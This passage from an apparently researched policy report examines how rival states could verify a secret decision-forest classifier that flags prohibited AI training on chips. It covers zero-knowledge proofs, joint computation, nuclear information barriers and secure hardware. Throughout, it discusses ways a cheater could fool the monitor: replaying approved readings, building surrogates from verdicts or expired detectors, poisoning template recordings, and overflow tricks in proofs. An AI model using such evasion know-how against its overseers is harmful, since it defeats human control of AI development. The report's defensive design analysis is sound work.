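4. When the inspected state questions a verdict, the owner proves that the sealed forest produced it from the recorded readings.

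The owner can also prove that it fitted the forest to a sealed set of labelled runs by an agreed method, which rules out a forest that somebody wrote by hand. *Sparrow* (Pappas and Papadopoulos) does this by checking the finished forest against the data, which takes less work than repeating the fitting, and anyone can verify the proof later. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) is faster, but the verifier has to take part while the owner produces the proof. That is enough between two states, but it would not convince a third government in a dispute.

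The published case closest to proving verdicts from a 400-tree forest is in *Scaling Intelligence* (Arsenis, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The last column of the table shows each measured time multiplied by the increase in the number of trees.

| What the owner proves | Measured time | Scaled to 400 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one tree on 5,000 samples (Zhang and colleagues) | 250 seconds | 28 hours |
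| Verdicts of 128 trees on 128 samples (Arsenis and colleagues) | Under 54 seconds | Under 3 minutes |
| Fitting of 64 trees to 16,384 samples, open to any verifier (Pappas and Papadopoulos) | 17.6 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| The same fitting, with the verifier taking part (Melissaris and colleagues) | 5.5 minutes | 35 minutes |

Both fitting times come from Melissaris and colleagues. They left out the part of the older method that proves the random sampling of the data, which takes about 30 per cent of that method's time. For a related kind of forest, they found that proving time grew in strict proportion to the number of trees.

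At the proving speed Arsenis and colleagues achieved, one verdict from 400 trees would take about 1.3 seconds to prove. A chip judged every 30 seconds would need about an hour of proving per day, so 100,000 chips would need about 4,400 proving machines running continuously. The inspected state could instead demand proofs for 300 randomly chosen verdicts once the owner has sealed them all. Proving these would take under seven minutes and, if 1 per cent of the verdicts were false, would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

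The scaled times are probably too low for Rahman and Tajdari's forest, which uses 166 features and has no limit on the depth of its trees. The trees in the last three rows had at most nine levels. Melissaris and colleagues hide each tree's shape by padding it to a full tree, so every extra level doubles the number of leaves, from 32 at a depth of 5 to more than 32,000 at a depth of 15. Rahman and Tajdari's 445,310 readings divide into only about 14,800 separate 30-second stretches, so most of the leaves at a depth of 15 would be padding. A treaty would probably cap the depth, which might make the classifier somewhat less accurate.

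The arithmetic also needs to change, because the same fitting can give slightly different results on two machines whose hardware rounds decimal numbers differently. Melissaris and colleagues rewrote their method to use a fixed number of digits, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the usual version's. Two states that fitted the same forest separately and compared the results would also need to use a fixed number of digits.

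Proofs about large neural networks take far longer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for a full proof of one run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. In the paper's alternative, which takes milliseconds, the owner seals a record of the whole computation and opens it at random points, but the openings include some of the model's weights. Opening a path through a decision tree in the same way would reveal the questions along it, so a state that demanded enough checks could rebuild the forest.

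### What a proof leaves open

An accuracy proof covers only the workloads in the test, and a proof of training shows only that the owner followed the agreed method. If both states chose ordinary workloads, a classifier could pass every test and still miss a well-disguised prohibited workload or flag a kind of permitted work that the tests left out. Each state has a reason to add permitted work of its own that might be wrongly flagged, but neither wants to contribute its best disguises.

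Nor do these proofs exclude undetectable backdoors, although the two states could use sealed commitments to draw the random numbers for the fitting together.

The proof also does not establish that the readings are genuine. If an operator replays readings from an approved run, the owner can truthfully prove that the sealed forest classified them as inference. A proved verdict is as informative as an unproved one, so the inspected state can still use verdicts to improve a surrogate.

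The proof system may have flaws. Melissaris and colleagues describe how a cheating owner could make numbers overflow during a proof, as a car's mileage counter rolls over to zero, and so reverse the result of a comparison. The owner could then pass off as valid a tree that the agreed method would never have produced. Proof systems can be public, so each state could have its own cryptographers look for such errors.

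### Three arrangements for two states

| Arrangement | Who knows the current criterion | How the inspected state checks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state keeps its own detector for the other | The state that built it | Proofs about the sealed detector | Each state can practise on its own |
| Both generate one detector that neither has seen | Neither | Joint tests | Either state can stop it working |
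| Both publish a detector when its successor takes over | As before, until publication | Reading the old version | The old version helps cheaters |

If each state keeps its own detector, the proofs let the inspected state check its rival's detector without seeing it. Each state could run its detector on the same test workloads, and the treaty could cap the false alarms allowed. A state that made its detector unusually strict would fail the test.

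A jointly generated detector needs much more cryptography. Each state would split its labelled runs into shares, and the two states' computers would fit the forest without combining the shares. The finished forest would also stay in shares, and the computers would work out each verdict jointly, so neither government would see any of the forest's questions or thresholds.

This would hide less than it seems to. Two forests fitted to the same data are nearly the same, so to keep the detector secret, each state would have to withhold its labelled runs from the other, and neither could then check the other's labels. Even so, each could build a surrogate from its own half of the data. If the detector missed a known disguise, no engineer could inspect it to find out why. A state that expected an alarm could also switch off its computer, so the treaty would have to treat that as a violation. Joint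 computation is much slower than ordinary computation, which would probably limit such a detector to a small sample of stored readings.

States can publish either kind of detector after it expires. When a new version takes over, they unseal the old one, and anyone can then check that it matches the hash, rerun its verdicts and look for bias. A state that had disputed an alarm would get an explanation, and a government tempted to rig its detector would know that its rival's engineers would read it within months.

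A cheater could also use the old version as an excellent surrogate for the current one, as Rahman and Tajdari's white-box cheater did with the previous classifier. Publication would let a cheater check whether the old detector had flagged a run still in progress. A delay of about a year would reduce both dangers, provided that new labelled runs and features had changed the detector in the meantime. Two states could each keep a sealed detector and publish it after such a delay without any joint fitting, which makes this the easiest combination to set up.

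### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Arms control inspectors have long had to judge objects they are not allowed to examine. Opening a warhead would reveal its design, so Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that verification has to accept some uncertainty. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let the IAEA monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium from weapons programmes while the material was still in secret forms.

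Shea, who headed the Agency's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the working group first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secret information, found none, and turned to information barriers. The instrument takes full measurements behind the barrier, compares them with public limits and shows inspectors only "pass" or "fail". To pass, an object had to contain plutonium with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as weapons material has, and a total mass above an agreed minimum.

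Both sides have to be able to examine such a device. CIVET, which Cankaya cites as a precedent for AI audits, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that inspectors can check completely. Its measuring method is open, and only the data are secret. A hidden workload classifier would also keep its detection limits secret from the inspected state. The Trilateral Initiative could publish its limits because real weapons plutonium is hard to imitate, whereas a programmer can alter a chip's readings.

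A stricter approach compares each warhead with a template, a reference measurement of a warhead known to be genuine. The template is secret, so the host would store it in its own building under both sides' seals, and neither side could open or replace it without the other noticing. The working group chose not to verify that objects were warheads, partly for security reasons and partly because it would have had to establish that the templates were authentic. Kimpson's detector has the same problem, because it uses recordings of approved work as a template, and a little hidden training in those recordings can stop it from detecting such training.

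Technical disagreements slowed the three parties, and a separate American-Russian deal on plutonium in 2000 drew away political attention, but by November 2001 they had almost settled the text of a model agreement. However, the Bush administration had announced on taking office that it did not support the disarmament steps agreed in 2000, which included support for the Initiative, and Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor. In 2002 the two new administrations ended the project, choosing to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea wrote in a later conference abstract. They left each state to make its own agreement with the IAEA.

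Shea had a stake in the project, but the joint working group also reported finding no technical obstacle to the IAEA's task. Engineers demonstrated a prototype measuring system in 2009, and Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, say the model agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones. Yet after six years of work on a pass-or-fail test with a few public limits, two governments declined to use it. They would have to accept considerably more to use a hidden classifier with hundreds of trees and regular new versions.

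### Whose chips run the detector

Secure hardware can do some of this work with less computation. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that runs a program out of the reach of the computer's owner and sends a signed statement identifying that program. An inspecting state could use one to run a hidden classifier inside the inspected state's data centre. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied the related task of checking that a company trains a neural network with the privacy protection it claims. It reports that full zero-knowledge proofs can multiply the computation more than a thousandfold even for small networks, whereas random checks by a secure processor added 4.4 to 14.9 per cent to the training time.

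The security of such a system depends on the processor's manufacturer. The secure processors that Ge and colleagues discuss come from the American companies Intel and AMD. China would have to believe that American intelligence could not break into them, and the United States would have to believe that China could not extract the classifier from a machine in its own building.

In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed open-source hardware guarantees, in which a small processor monitors an AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Both states could study the published design, but they would also need to know that the factory had followed it, and Cankaya doubts that they could. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which even an electron microscope could hardly detect.

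Cankaya proposes that each side trust only its own computer. The inspected state, the inspecting state and a third party would each put a machine in a guarded room at the data centre. All three machines would receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only if their outputs matched. The parts that both sides have to trust would be simple, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light, which an inspector can check under a microscope. A machine could still leak one bit of information if it were programmed to produce a mismatch, so the treaty would need to limit the number of mismatches.

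| Method | What a state has to trust |
|---|---|
| Secret sharing | That too few share-holders will collude |
| Joint computation | Its own computer, and the other state's willingness to continue |
| Sealed commitments and proofs | The mathematics, the proof software and the readings |
| Information barriers | Its own inspection of the device |
| Secure processors | The manufacturer and the government behind it |
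| Open-source hardware | The factory that made the chip |
| Three machines that must agree | Its own machine, the simple shared parts and the guards |

Three machines that repeat each other's work must all run the same program, so a hidden classifier would have to sit on the inspected state's own computer. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that problem. The inspecting state's machine would compute the verdict and prove that it came from the sealed forest. The inspected state's machine would check the proof before letting the verdict leave the room. The inspected state would not see the trees, and the inspecting state would receive only the verdict. Proving times for forests make this plausible for sampled verdicts, but nobody appears to have built it.
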